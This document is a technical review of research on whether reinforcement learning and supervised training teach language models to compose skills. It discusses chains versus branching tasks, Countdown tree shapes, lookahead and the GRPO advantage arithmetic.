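In June 2026 *Select and Improve* reported a result that seems to contradict theirs. Its problems use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping back to 0 at 11, and are written in made-up symbols. A composed problem links several small ones, so that the answer to one appears in the next. In one example, without the symbols, the first part is to find the number that gives 5 when multiplied by 5, and the second is to find the number that gives 1 when added to the first answer. The answers are 1 and 0.

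The researchers gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, supervised training on separate problems and, in one condition, also on composed problems with two parts. They then used reinforcement learning on composed problems with three to five parts. The model trained on two-part problems improved substantially, but the other did not improve at all, even though it had the separate skills. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' work and concludes that reinforcement learning can extend composition but does not teach it from scratch.

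The arithmetic of reinforcement learning suggests a way to reconcile the two. Most of these studies use a method called GRPO, in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt then counts in the update with the weight

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *r* is its reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, it has a weight of about 3.9 and each failure has a weight of about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning of this kind can therefore make a rare success common, but it needs the rare success first.

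Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, gives this explanation for the conflicting results. Qu distinguishes between having every skill a solution needs and being able to produce a whole solution within a feasible number of attempts. Qu tests the distinction with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping round at ten. Applying F and then G to 40721 gives 07214 and then 37214. Applying them in the opposite order gives 07217. Each test problem applies two to four operations and includes both F and G.

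The table shows accuracy with a single attempt on these mixed problems, before and after the same reinforcement learning.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, plus 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
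| F only, plus 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

All three models that had learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, yet none solved any of the 150 mixed test problems in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning did not change this for the two Qwen models. Training on a hundred mixed examples was enough to produce some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then increased their number.

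Gemma rose from zero to 47.6% without any mixed examples, which seems to contradict the explanation. Qu later found in the training logs that, before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. This makes the result consistent with the explanation, but only after the fact. It also shows how hard the explanation is to use for prediction, because testing Gemma on 150 problems, with 64 attempts each, had not revealed this ability.

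The models in the last row of the table had never practised G on its own and scored close to zero when asked to perform it alone, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions. A model can evidently learn an operation from composed examples without being able to perform it alone. This fits poorly with the view that a model first learns atomic skills and then learns to combine them. *From Atomic to Composite*, a 2026 study that used multi-step questions about invented biographies, does support that view. It found that reinforcement learning generalised only when the model had sufficient atomic skills.

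The first-stage model of Yuan and colleagues solved most pairs given enough attempts. This suggests that Qu's account of their experiment, in which the model had the skills but rarely produced whole solutions, doesn't hold for pairs. Even at a 10% success rate, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 81% of the time, so reinforcement learning had plenty of correct solutions to reward. *Select and Improve* started reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts, with groups of only eight attempts, and its model may never have reached a correct answer. That would remove the contradiction, but it is a guess, because the paper doesn't report pass@k for its composed problems.

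### The case for supervised examples

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, attribute composition to supervised examples and very little of it to reinforcement learning. Their domain has 119 operations on coloured grids. The model sees grids before and after a hidden transformation and must write a program that performs it. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 64 programs is right. After supervised training on single operations only, reinforcement learning produced no two-operation solutions. With 250 suitable two-operation examples, supervised training alone solved 33.6% of problems. Adding reinforcement learning gained 2.1 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more.

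An example was suitable if no single operation could replace it. Mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is one of the 119 operations, so a model can't learn to combine operations from this pair. Ma and Anand filtered out such pairs and also chose the displayed grids so that no single operation would fit them by accident. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on examples that passed both filters solved 18.3% of two-operation problems. With carelessly chosen grids the figure was 6.9%, and with replaceable pairs it was 0.6% at best. Yuan and colleagues describe no comparable filter for their string functions, so their training pairs probably included some that were useless for learning to combine functions.

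The grid models also generalized poorly to problems with more operations than they had seen in training. Adding 500 three-operation examples raised accuracy on three-operation problems from 1.0% to 10.6%, but accuracy on four-operation problems rose only from 1.4% to 2.4%. In the string experiment, by contrast, training on pairs carried over to triples and longer chains. The most likely reason is that the string prompt states which functions to apply and in what order, while the grid model has to find them. Ignoring restrictions on which operations fit together, 119 operations give about 14,000 ordered pairs and 1.7 million ordered triples, so each extra operation makes the search much harder even if the operation itself is no harder to carry out.

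Practice on short chains does not always help with longer ones, even when a problem spells out its steps. In *Select and Improve*, a model that worked forwards through calculations already scored 97.1% on direct calculations with six to nine steps. After reinforcement learning on problems with two to five steps, the same lengths as in its supervised training, its score fell to 91.7%. In *Composition-RL*, by contrast, training on pairs of linked mathematics problems raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on triples from 40.27% to 69.39%. The model solved 40% of triples before this training, so it could already combine skills, and the gain is better evidence of improved reliability than of a new ability.

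Supervised training can also teach a model to solve problems much longer than those it trained on. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, built a benchmark called Atom-Task from five operations on sequences of symbols, such as reversing and rotating. Their example solutions follow a rigid format, with the current sequence and the remaining operations written out at each step. After training only on single steps, Qwen3-4B solved 91.8% of three-step problems but only 22.3% of nine-step ones. When trained on three-step solutions, it solved 79.3% of nine-step problems. When the researchers left one operation out of all the multi-step examples and taught it only in single-step ones, accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation.

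Rejection fine-tuning did far worse for Yuan and colleagues, and the format is a plausible reason. It trains the model on whatever the model wrote before reaching a correct answer, while every step in the Atom-Task solutions has the same format. When Liang and colleagues removed the remaining operations and the repeated input from the text, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%. Without any written steps, the model trained on three-step problems solved only 5.1% of nine-step ones.

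They also prove a bound on how errors add up. Training penalises a model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct token. If the model's most likely token is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most one half, so the penalty is at least log 2. A step of *k* tokens that contains such an error has an average penalty per token of at least (log 2)/*k*. The chance of getting a step wrong is therefore at most *k*/log 2 times its expected average penalty, and the chance of getting any step wrong is at most the sum of these bounds. As with the bound of He and colleagues, training on short problems is enough only if the steps in a long problem resemble those in training and the model has learned them very well. The single-step results suggest that one of these conditions failed. A score of 91.8% at three steps implies about 97% per step, which would give 77% at nine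 steps under the product rule, but the actual score was 22.3%.

### When several steps become one

These experiments all fix the atomic skills in advance and count steps in terms of them. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning can change what counts as a step. They trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language of 20 letters, in which rules replace a letter with a string. One rule turns b into dff, and the reverse move, a contraction, turns dff back into b. The model first learned from random sequences of single moves in both directions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to contract a long string to one given letter.

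The reward depended only on the format and the last letter, so a step could break the rules of the language without penalty. The model also had a limit of 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, so it could solve those only by taking shortcuts.

The model learned to merge contractions into valid single steps. Suppose that ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a. Then bae becomes bc, which becomes a. After enough training, the model wrote bae → a as a single step. These merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single contractions. Later the model also learned to perform independent contractions together, as in dffae → bc. On the two hardest groups of problems, the original model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model found solutions within 16.

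Rejection fine-tuning produced plenty of shortcuts as well, but most of them were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the difference to the failed attempts, which rejection fine-tuning throws away. Suppose that *n* of *G* attempts at a problem succeed, and that a certain step occurs in *k*₊ of the successes and *k*₋ of the failures. Adding up the weights in GRPO shows that the method strengthens or weakens the step in proportion to

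*k*₊/*n* − *k*₋/(*G* − *n*).

If an invalid step occurs in two of four successes and nine of twelve failures, its rate in successes minus its rate in failures is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so reinforcement learning makes it rarer. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so the two that contain the step train the model to repeat it. The same mechanism could have helped reinforcement learning in the string experiment, where a response that skipped a function would sometimes succeed by luck but usually fail.

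Merged steps became common only if the training data used before reinforcement learning often contained several contractions in a row. In a control condition, contractions were about as frequent but more often isolated, and the model developed far fewer shortcuts. As in *Select and Improve*, practicing steps in sequence had more effect than practicing them individually.

The researchers repeated the main result with Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logical circuits one gate at a time. They tested it on four groups of 40 problems, each group further over the length limit than the last. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems in these groups, and each of these solutions contained at least one merged step. The model had also learned more than a list of shortcuts, since it could apply a simplification that no training problem had required. It correctly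 reduced X OR (Y XOR Y) to X, which is valid because Y XOR Y is always false, in seven of the nine test circuits where the researchers looked for this simplification.

Whether a skill is atomic therefore depends on the rule book and the stage of training. Contracting bae to a takes two steps in the grammar but one in the trace, and the grid language counts a half-turn as one operation although two mirrorings give the same result. This affects any test of the product rule. If a model merges steps, it has fewer chances to go wrong than the researcher counts, and its written solution is shallower. A model that succeeds on longer problems may have become better at carrying out long chains, or it may have shortened them.

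### Branching, merging and shape

In a pure chain of functions, the model never has to hold one result while computing another, use a result twice, or decide which of two independent parts to do first. In the terms used for recurrent networks, a chain of any length has memory rank 1. A model that had learned only to apply the next function to the latest string would score as well on these tests as one that could combine results in any arrangement.

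The same limit applies to the finding that models do better when they write out their full state. In Atom-Task, the state is one sequence and a list of remaining operations. The state in a merging task would also have to include every earlier result the model still needs, and the benchmark contains no merging tasks.

The letter language of Abdulsalam and colleagues does include problems with independent steps. In dffae, dff and ae can be contracted independently, and contracting bc to a requires both results. But the researchers grouped their problems by the length of the shortest rule-by-rule solution, so a shallow tree and a chain of the same length fall into the same group. Separating the effect of shape from that of length requires problems with the same number of steps in different arrangements, which Countdown offers starting at four numbers.

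## Countdown: the same number of steps in different tree shapes

Countdown comes from a British television show that began in 1982. In its numbers round, players draw six numbers and combine them using only the four standard operations to reach a target (Alliot, 2015, *(The Final) Countdown*). Language-model researchers mostly use smaller versions with three or four numbers, each of which must be used once. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) gives the example of reaching 96 from 86, 28, 13 and 31. One solution is (86 + 28) − (31 − 13).

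Any solution with four numbers takes three operations, whatever the shape of its tree. Park and colleagues trained models on such puzzles and tracked which shapes the models mastered first. They concluded that the main barrier to learning complex reasoning is structure rather than length.

### From answers to patterns

A model that writes 9 × (3 + 2) has used the same skill as one that writes (3 + 2) × 9. To count such answers together, Park and colleagues replace the numbers with letters and rewrite the expression in a standard form, which they call a pattern. They drop unnecessary brackets and use addition and multiplication instead of subtraction and division where possible, so A − (B − C) becomes A + B − C after the letters are reassigned in order. Where order doesn't affect the result, they put the part with more numbers first, so both answers above become (A + B) × C.

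Three numbers can be bracketed in two ways, with 16 choices of operators, which makes 32 expressions. The rules reduce these to 18 patterns. Four numbers can be bracketed in five ways, with 64 choices of operators, which makes 320 expressions. These reduce to 96 patterns, so the study tracks 114 patterns in all.

Park and colleagues then label each pattern left-heavy, balanced or right-heavy. The larger part of a sum or product always goes first, so every right-heavy pattern has a subtraction or a division at its root. Left-heavy and right-heavy patterns can therefore be compared only for those two operators.

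The labels also depend on the rules in less obvious ways. A − B ÷ C − D counts as right-heavy because it equals A − (B ÷ C + D), but a model can also compute it from left to right as (A − B ÷ C) − D. The label describes the standard form, which may not match the order in which the model worked.

### Why most puzzles are sums

For a given set of four numbers, there are 120 ways to write the sum A + B + C + D but only one way to write a particular A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). The sum has 120 because its numbers can go in 24 orders and its brackets can be placed in five ways. Park and colleagues argue that datasets built from random expressions therefore contain far too many sums.

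The ratio of 120 to 1 is right for a solver who guesses expressions to hit a given target, but it is too high for the make-up of a dataset. Reordering the numbers in A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) usually gives a different target, and so another puzzle with the same pattern. Random generation therefore produces the sum only five times as often as the division pattern, because the sum can be bracketed in five ways. The counting argument also applies equally to A × B × C × D, so it can't explain why sums outnumber products. Park and colleagues' other explanation can, because targets have to be whole numbers from 1 to 99, and products are usually too large, while quotients are seldom whole.

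Whatever the cause, the imbalance is severe. Park and colleagues took 10,000 puzzles from the training data of TinyZero, a popular open project, and found that 18 of the 114 patterns gave no solution to any of them. In the test portion, 36 patterns were missing. Two other programs for generating puzzles reject any solution that has a fraction as an intermediate result. This rules out 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24, where the bracket equals ⅓. People also find this solution very hard.

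To correct this, Park and colleagues chose the pattern first, filled it with random numbers from 1 to 99, and kept the puzzle if the target was a whole number in the same range. They aimed for 4,000 puzzles per pattern. Fifteen patterns produced fewer even after ten million tries, including A × B × C × D, which produced only 188. In total they generated 418,619 training puzzles and set aside ten more per pattern for testing.

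They also trained a model on the TinyZero data for comparison. Its accuracy rose smoothly, but it never became reliable on most of the four-number patterns, and at least a tenth of them never appeared in its answers. TinyZero's own test puzzles would partly hide this failure, because 36 of the patterns play no role in them.

### Longer puzzles

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on three- and four-number puzzles. An answer earned 0.1 points for correct formatting and up to 0.9 more for being right. The two smaller models often earned only the 0.1 points for formatting and stopped writing out their reasoning. To avoid this, Park and colleagues started the runs with 16 or 8 attempts per puzzle instead of four. Their averages include only the runs that succeeded, two or three for each model.

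The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt, with pass@32 in brackets. The figures for the 7B model come from just before its training reward began to fall.

| Numbers in the puzzle | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three (trained) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| Four (trained) | 0.82 (0.93) | 0.81 (0.94) | 0.86 (0.98) |
| Five (new) | 0.36 (0.68) | 0.39 (0.68) | 0.46 (0.75) |
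| Six (new) | 0.10 (0.41) | 0.18 (0.45) | 0.17 (0.45) |

Before training, the 1.5B model solved only 2% of five-number puzzles in 32 attempts, so the gain is large, but it is uneven. The trained model never solved about a third of the puzzles and succeeded about half the time on the rest. It got 13% of the puzzles right in all 32 attempts. If it had a 36% chance on every puzzle, it would almost certainly solve each one at least once. Pass@32 alone would make the result look like a fairly general ability to handle longer problems.

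Accuracy also falls much faster than the product rule predicts. A score of 0.82 over three operations corresponds to about 0.94 per operation, which would give 0.77 over four, but the model scored 0.36. However, going from four numbers to five gives the model many more candidate expressions to search through, as well as an extra operation to carry out.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) multiplies the possible orders, bracketings and operators for six numbers and gets 30,965,760 constructions. The same formula gives 192 for three numbers, 7,680 for four and 430,080 for five. Going from four numbers to five adds one step to the answer but makes the search space 56 times larger. Deciding whether a target is reachable is NP-complete in general, so no known method stays fast on every puzzle as puzzles get larger.

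The search forms its own tree, separate from the expression tree. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) describes it as a tree in which each node is a set of available numbers. A move combines two of them with an operation and puts the result back. Four numbers give 1,152 paths through this tree (fewer than 7,680, mainly because the count ignores the order of the two numbers in each operation). A model can try and reject many expressions in its reasoning trace before it gives an answer with three operations, so the trace for a short, balanced answer may be much longer than that for a lopsided one.

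### Withheld patterns

To test for new combinations at a familiar size, Park and colleagues withheld A ÷ B + C and 14 related four-number patterns from training. Six of the four-number patterns contain A ÷ B + C directly, as (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D does. The other eight reduce to it after one operation. In (A + B) ÷ C + D, for example, adding A and B leaves one number divided by another, plus a third.

The researchers withheld tree shapes with particular operators in them, although the abstract describes the outcome as generalisation to unseen tree shapes. For example, they withheld A ÷ B + C from training but kept A × B + C and A ÷ B − C, which have the same shape. The test therefore concerns compositional generalisation, and success on it would not show that a model can handle an unfamiliar arrangement of steps.

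The 1.5B model recovered much of the family of patterns. In about 10,240 samples, correct uses of A ÷ B + C rose from 127 before reinforcement learning to 5,631 after it, and this three-number pattern appeared before the four-number ones built on it. Among the four-number patterns, the balanced A ÷ B + C ÷ D reached 7,159 correct uses and A − B ÷ C − D, which counts as right-heavy, reached 5,078, but the left-heavy (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D reached only 21.

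The last two figures are the reverse of what we would expect if balanced patterns were easiest in general and right-heavy ones hardest. This may be partly because the model can write A − B ÷ C − D from left to right. The operators could also matter, since (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D needs a sum that is divisible by D. The shape label is a poor guide to which withheld patterns the model recovered.

The count of 127 also limits what "unseen" can mean here. Dividing two numbers and adding a third is ordinary arithmetic, and a model trained on a large part of the internet will have processed many examples of it. Counts that Park and colleagues added in the October 2026 version of their paper show that, before reinforcement learning, the model already used A ÷ B + C correctly in about 1.2% of samples. As in Qu's experiments with digit strings, reinforcement learning may have made a rare success common, and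 practice on other patterns seems to have been enough to do this.

Even that is not certain, because a puzzle generated from one pattern can have a solution in another. For example, a puzzle might give the numbers 2, 4 and 8 and the target 4. The solution 8 × 2 ÷ 4 follows the pattern A × B ÷ C, which remained in training, but 8 ÷ 4 + 2 also equals 4 and follows a withheld pattern. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, so a model that tried the second solution would be rewarded for it. Park and colleagues describe no filter for such puzzles, though a computer could quickly find them by trying all 15 withheld patterns on every training puzzle.

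In a broader test reported in an earlier version of the paper, models trained on a random half of the patterns still used more than 95% of all patterns and averaged close to 70% accuracy. When the researchers left out all the right-heavy patterns with a subtraction or division at the root, none of the three runs got past collecting points for formatting. Runs on three-number puzzles alone failed in the same way, while all three runs on four-number puzzles alone succeeded. The patterns that are hardest for a trained model seem to help a small model start learning, though three runs per condition is not many.

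### Precision by shape

The main comparison uses precision, which Park and colleagues calculate for each pattern by dividing the number of correct uses by the total number of uses. They then average precision over patterns with the same shape and root operator.

Among patterns with a division at the root, the 1.5B model had a precision of 0.88 on balanced shapes, 0.77 on left-heavy ones and 0.61 on right-heavy ones. All these patterns use three operations, so a product rule with the same success rate for every operation would predict the same precision for each shape.

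Precision is the share of a model's uses of a pattern that are correct, not the share of puzzles it solves. If a thousand puzzles needed a pattern and a model used it only ten times, nine of them correctly, its precision would be 0.9. Precision can also be low because of how a model guesses. If it tries right-heavy expressions only after simpler ones have failed, many of those attempts will be guesses, and precision will be low even if the model computes such expressions well.

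Park and colleagues attribute the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy expressions to the lookahead bottleneck. In 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24, a model has to write "8 ÷" before it writes the bracketed part that makes this the right start. In a left-heavy expression such as (A + B) × C − D, each new operator applies to something the model has already written and could have calculated.

The models write a reasoning trace before they answer, which in principle removes the problem. A model could note that 24 is 8 ÷ ⅓ and look for a way to make ⅓, or compute the bracket first and then build the expression around it. The explanation therefore holds only if models mostly write out complete expressions from left to right and check each one afterwards.

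The division figures have at least two other explanations. One is that the patterns differ in operators as well as shape. The balanced (A + B) ÷ (C − D) contains one division, while the right-heavy A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) contains two. Suppose a model gets 98% of additions and subtractions right and 85% of divisions. The product rule then predicts 82% for the first pattern and 71% for the second, even if shape has no effect.

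The other is fractions. Inputs and targets are whole numbers, so when a left-heavy pattern ends in division by D, the part before that division must equal the target times D, which is whole. In standard form, the earlier results are whole too. But the bracket can be a fraction in A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), A ÷ (B ÷ C − D) and A ÷ (B ÷ C + D). A model that rounds 8 ÷ 3 to 2.67 will get 24.24 for 8 ÷ (3 − 2.67) and reject a correct solution. Park and colleagues made the dataset more complete by allowing these puzzles back in, but they also made some right-heavy patterns harder for a reason unrelated to the order of writing.

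Fractions can't explain a gap between left-heavy and right-heavy subtraction patterns, because neither kind requires them. The 1.5B model has such a gap. It almost disappears for the 3B model, with 0.78 for left-heavy patterns and 0.76 for right-heavy ones. The 3B model's division figures are also close, at 0.77 and 0.76. The 7B model shows no clear gap for subtraction. Differences of this size mean little with so few runs. For subtraction patterns of all shapes together, the standard deviation between runs was 0.09 for the 1.5B model and 0.06 for the 7B.

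The ranking is better supported than the size of the gaps. Park and colleagues also plotted how many patterns of each shape a model had mastered as training went on. They found the same order in all three Qwen2.5 models and in Qwen3-1.7B, with balanced shapes first and right-heavy ones last. Llama-3.2-3B showed it too, after a little supervised training on the answer format. The order did not change when they varied the precision required for mastery, left out the 15 patterns with too few puzzles, or analysed the raw expressions without rewriting them.

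When training continued past the 7B model's best point, the model improved on right-heavy patterns but got worse on the others.

### Prefix notation

In prefix notation, which puts each operator before its operands, a model has to look ahead for left-heavy shapes as well as right-heavy ones. When Park and colleagues trained the 3B model to answer in this notation, the difference between left-heavy and right-heavy shapes largely disappeared. The fractions and the mix of operators were unchanged, so this result favours the lookahead explanation over both alternatives.

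The result would be stronger evidence if Park and colleagues had used the 1.5B model, because the 3B model had little difference in final precision to remove. They also present the result as a plot of the model's progress in training, without a table of precision by shape.

A third format, in which the model lists its operations one at a time, would give a cleaner test. Several Countdown studies use it. For example, *The Confidence Shortcut* writes its solution for 96 as 86 + 28 = 114, then 31 − 13 = 18, then 114 − 18 = 96. In this format, A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) begins with C ÷ D, and the model doesn't have to commit to more in advance for a right-heavy solution than for a left-heavy one. If the need to look ahead while writing fully explains the gap, this format should close it by making right-heavy patterns easier, whereas prefix notation closes it by making left-heavy ones harder.

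*The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that writing order matters, using a task that involves no search. The researchers had one model turn an arithmetic expression into a word problem without mathematical symbols, and another recover the expression from the text. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,450 expressions. Trees that branch to the right led to more failures than trees of the same size that branch to the left, and at least 73.6% of all failures arose in writing the word problem. The writer had the whole tree from the start and did not have to guess what came next, so right-heavy structure must cause some trouble apart from the need to find a solution, perhaps because nested phrases in English are hard to make unambiguous.

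In the same study, the number of operations had a large effect on accuracy. For the four strongest models, accuracy fell from 88% with three operators to 71% with eight. For open models with at least eight billion parameters, it fell from 64% with two operators to 13% with eight.

Diffusion language models start with masked or noisy text and can fill in tokens in any order, rather than writing from left to right. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) found that they beat conventional models on Countdown, especially on harder puzzles. *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that most diffusion variants outperform much larger conventional models and attributes this to decoding in any order. These results fit the idea that planning is a bottleneck in Countdown. They provide little evidence about left- versus right-branching trees, because the answers are lists of steps and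 the scores are not separated by tree shape. In the word-problem study, the two diffusion models did no better than conventional models of similar size.

Another approach is to train a conventional model to predict several tokens ahead. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) on Countdown and on 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. They describe both as tasks in which the model must work out the full solution before its first token. Predicting seven tokens ahead raised accuracy on 3-SAT from 10.40% to 87.47%, but on Countdown only from 60.27% to 64.93%. If a lack of lookahead were the main obstacle in Countdown, the gain would probably be larger, although an average over all puzzles could hide a big improvement on right-heavy ones.

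*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) found that models that write from left to right can learn to look ahead perfectly on other planning tasks, given enough data and a suitable training objective. They learn this slowly, after a long period in which they master only the simplest transitions. "Fundamental bottleneck", the term Park and colleagues use for right-heavy structures in such models, is therefore too strong. A difficulty in training would also fit the Countdown results, where the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy structures is large in the smallest model and hard to detect in the larger ones.

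### Supervised training reverses the order

The supervised comparison is harder to reconcile with the lookahead explanation. Park and colleagues trained the 1.5B model to imitate one correct solution per puzzle, with no reasoning trace. The model mastered the right-heavy four-number patterns first, then the left-heavy ones, and the balanced ones last, the reverse of the order under reinforcement learning.

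Without a trace, the model cannot try out expressions before it answers. It must produce "8 ÷" immediately, before writing the rest of the solution. If right-heavy patterns are hard because they require committing early, they should have been even harder for this model.

Park and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is inherent to reinforcement learning. This is hard to reconcile with their statement in the same paper that the difficulty comes from the structure of skill composition rather than from incidental features of the data. If the difficulty came from the structure, the hierarchy should not reverse when the training method changes.

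The difference may arise because the two training methods give the model different amounts of practice on each pattern. The supervised data contains thousands of worked solutions for nearly every pattern, whether or not the model would produce them itself. In reinforcement learning, the puzzles are balanced, but the model practises whatever expressions it tends to write, so a pattern it seldom tries earns few rewards. Right-heavy divisions have few equivalent forms, so the model would rarely write one and would learn them late. This would explain why the order disappears under supervised training, but not why it reverses.

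The reversal rests on a single run with weak results. The supervised model averaged 38% on four-number puzzles, against 83% after reinforcement learning, and mastered so few patterns that the researchers had to lower the required precision to 50% to see any order among the tree shapes. On five-number puzzles, which it solved only 9% of the time, the shapes differed in coverage, meaning how many of their patterns the model used at all, and their order was the same as under reinforcement learning. A second supervised model, trained on solutions that included a trace of randomly chosen failed attempts, scored 3% on four-number puzzles. Better supervised runs could easily change these results.

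### Length, structure and search

Left-heavy and right-heavy expressions with four numbers are both chains and differ only in the order in which they are written. The lookahead bottleneck is therefore a claim about notation, and it doesn't show whether applying skills in sequence is harder for a model than combining separate results.

Only the balanced shape has a merge, so only the comparison of balanced patterns with the other two is relevant to chains and trees. Balanced patterns were the easiest under reinforcement learning, but they should have been the hardest if the main difficulty were keeping one result while computing another. Their lower depth could explain this, but so could the mix of operators, since balanced divisions tend to contain fewer other divisions.

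Three patterns would allow a fairer comparison:

A ÷ B − C ÷ D

(A ÷ B − C) ÷ D

A ÷ (B − C ÷ D)

All three patterns have two divisions and one subtraction, so the product rule predicts the same success rate for each, even if division is harder than subtraction. The first is balanced, the second left-heavy and the third right-heavy. But the first has a subtraction at its root and the others have a division, so averages taken separately for each root operator don't compare the first with the other two. A study could also remove the search by telling the model which pattern to use or giving it the expression to evaluate. *The Confidence Shortcut* notes that puzzles with more valid solutions are generally easier, so patterns may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to carrying out their steps.

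The results give less support to the claim that length is not the main barrier. For the 1.5B model, the largest difference between shapes in the division patterns was 0.88 against 0.61. Its average accuracy fell from 1.00 on three-number puzzles to 0.10 on six-number puzzles. These are different measures, and the second drop is not due to length alone, because the longer puzzles were also new to the model and much harder to search. But for the same reason, the experiment can't show that length is unimportant.

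The results rule out the simplest chain account, in which only the number of steps matters, at least for small models learning this puzzle, because three operations were harder in some arrangements than in others. Park and colleagues expect the same to be true of writing programs and using tools in several steps, and have made a first attempt to test it on formal proofs. Their Countdown data don't show how much of the difference comes from the dependencies between steps and how much from the operators, the notation and the search for an answer.

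## Direct comparisons of chains with branching and merging tasks

In Countdown, a model chooses the shape of its solution. In September 2026, He and colleagues gave models tasks with a prescribed procedure, some of them chains and others with branches that merge. Models did worst on the branching tasks, whereas branching had been the easiest shape in Countdown. The differences between the two experiments besides shape are large enough to explain the opposite results.

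### Three levels of composition

He et al. sort composed tasks into three levels. A Level I task repeats one skill in a chain, a Level II task chains several different skills, and a Level III task has a graph with branches or merges. They expect each level to keep the difficulties of the previous one and add another. Level I tests whether a model can keep applying the same skill, Level II adds switching between skills, and Level III adds returning to results from other branches.

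The tasks involve data structures, which are ways for a program to organise information. A binary search tree, for example, keeps smaller values to the left of each node and larger ones to the right. Inserting 5, 2 and 8 into an empty tree puts 5 at the top, 2 on its left and 8 on its right. Deleting 2 and then inserting 3 puts 3 where 2 was. The three insertions are a Level I task, and all five operations are a Level II task. The result is a tree, but the dependency graph is a chain, because each operation acts on the tree left by the previous one.

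The Level III task is to build a segment tree, which divides a list of numbers into halves, quarters and so on, down to single numbers, and stores a summary of every part. The summary has four entries: the total, the largest sum of a run starting at the left end, the largest sum of a run ending at the right end, and the largest sum of any run. For the list 3, −4, 5, 2, the left half has the summary (−1, 3, −1, 3) and the right half has (7, 7, 7, 7). To merge them, the model adds the totals to get 6. The largest sum from the left end is the larger of the left half's entry, 3, and the left half's total plus the right half's entry, −1 + 7 = 6. Similar comparisons give the last two entries, and the merged summary is (6, 6, 7, 7). The model can summarize the two halves in either order, but it must have both summaries before it can merge them.

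The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one version on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of a given list, and another on composed tasks. Both versions trained for 30 steps, with 128 problems per step and five attempts at each problem, and earned a reward only for a correct final answer. A problem's length is the size of its data structure and, for a chain, also the number of operations. Training problems had lengths from 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths up to 30. The chains used five data structures, including lists, binary search trees and heaps. The researchers repeated the Level II experiment with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

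### What carried over

At all three levels, practice on single operations helped little with composed tasks. Practice on composed tasks did help with single operations, and in Level II the two versions did about equally well on them. The other two models showed the same asymmetry.

The gap widened from level to level. Training on single operations improved performance on composed tasks only marginally in Level I, and little or not at all in Level II. In Level III, all versions, including the untrained model, were almost perfect on single operations. But the version trained on single operations barely beat the untrained one at building whole segment trees, and its accuracy soon fell to nearly zero as the lists grew. The version trained on whole segment trees did much better, though its accuracy also dropped steeply.

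*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on atomic skills may bring no benefit on composite tasks. In the string-function experiments of Yuan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on single functions also did little to improve performance on nested ones.

Although both versions trained for the same number of steps, the second carried out several times as many operations, because a composed problem of length eight contains eight operations. The extra practice did not make it clearly better at single operations, which suggests that it gained skill in carrying results forward. Training both versions on the same number of operations would settle this.

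He and colleagues also grouped the Level II problems by how often they switch between insertion and deletion. On problems with more switches, the model trained on single operations stayed close to the untrained model, and they conclude that it had not learned the transitions. Their generator chooses insertion with probability 0.7 and deletion with probability 0.3, so problems with many switches also tend to contain more deletions. If deletions are harder, they account for part of the effect.

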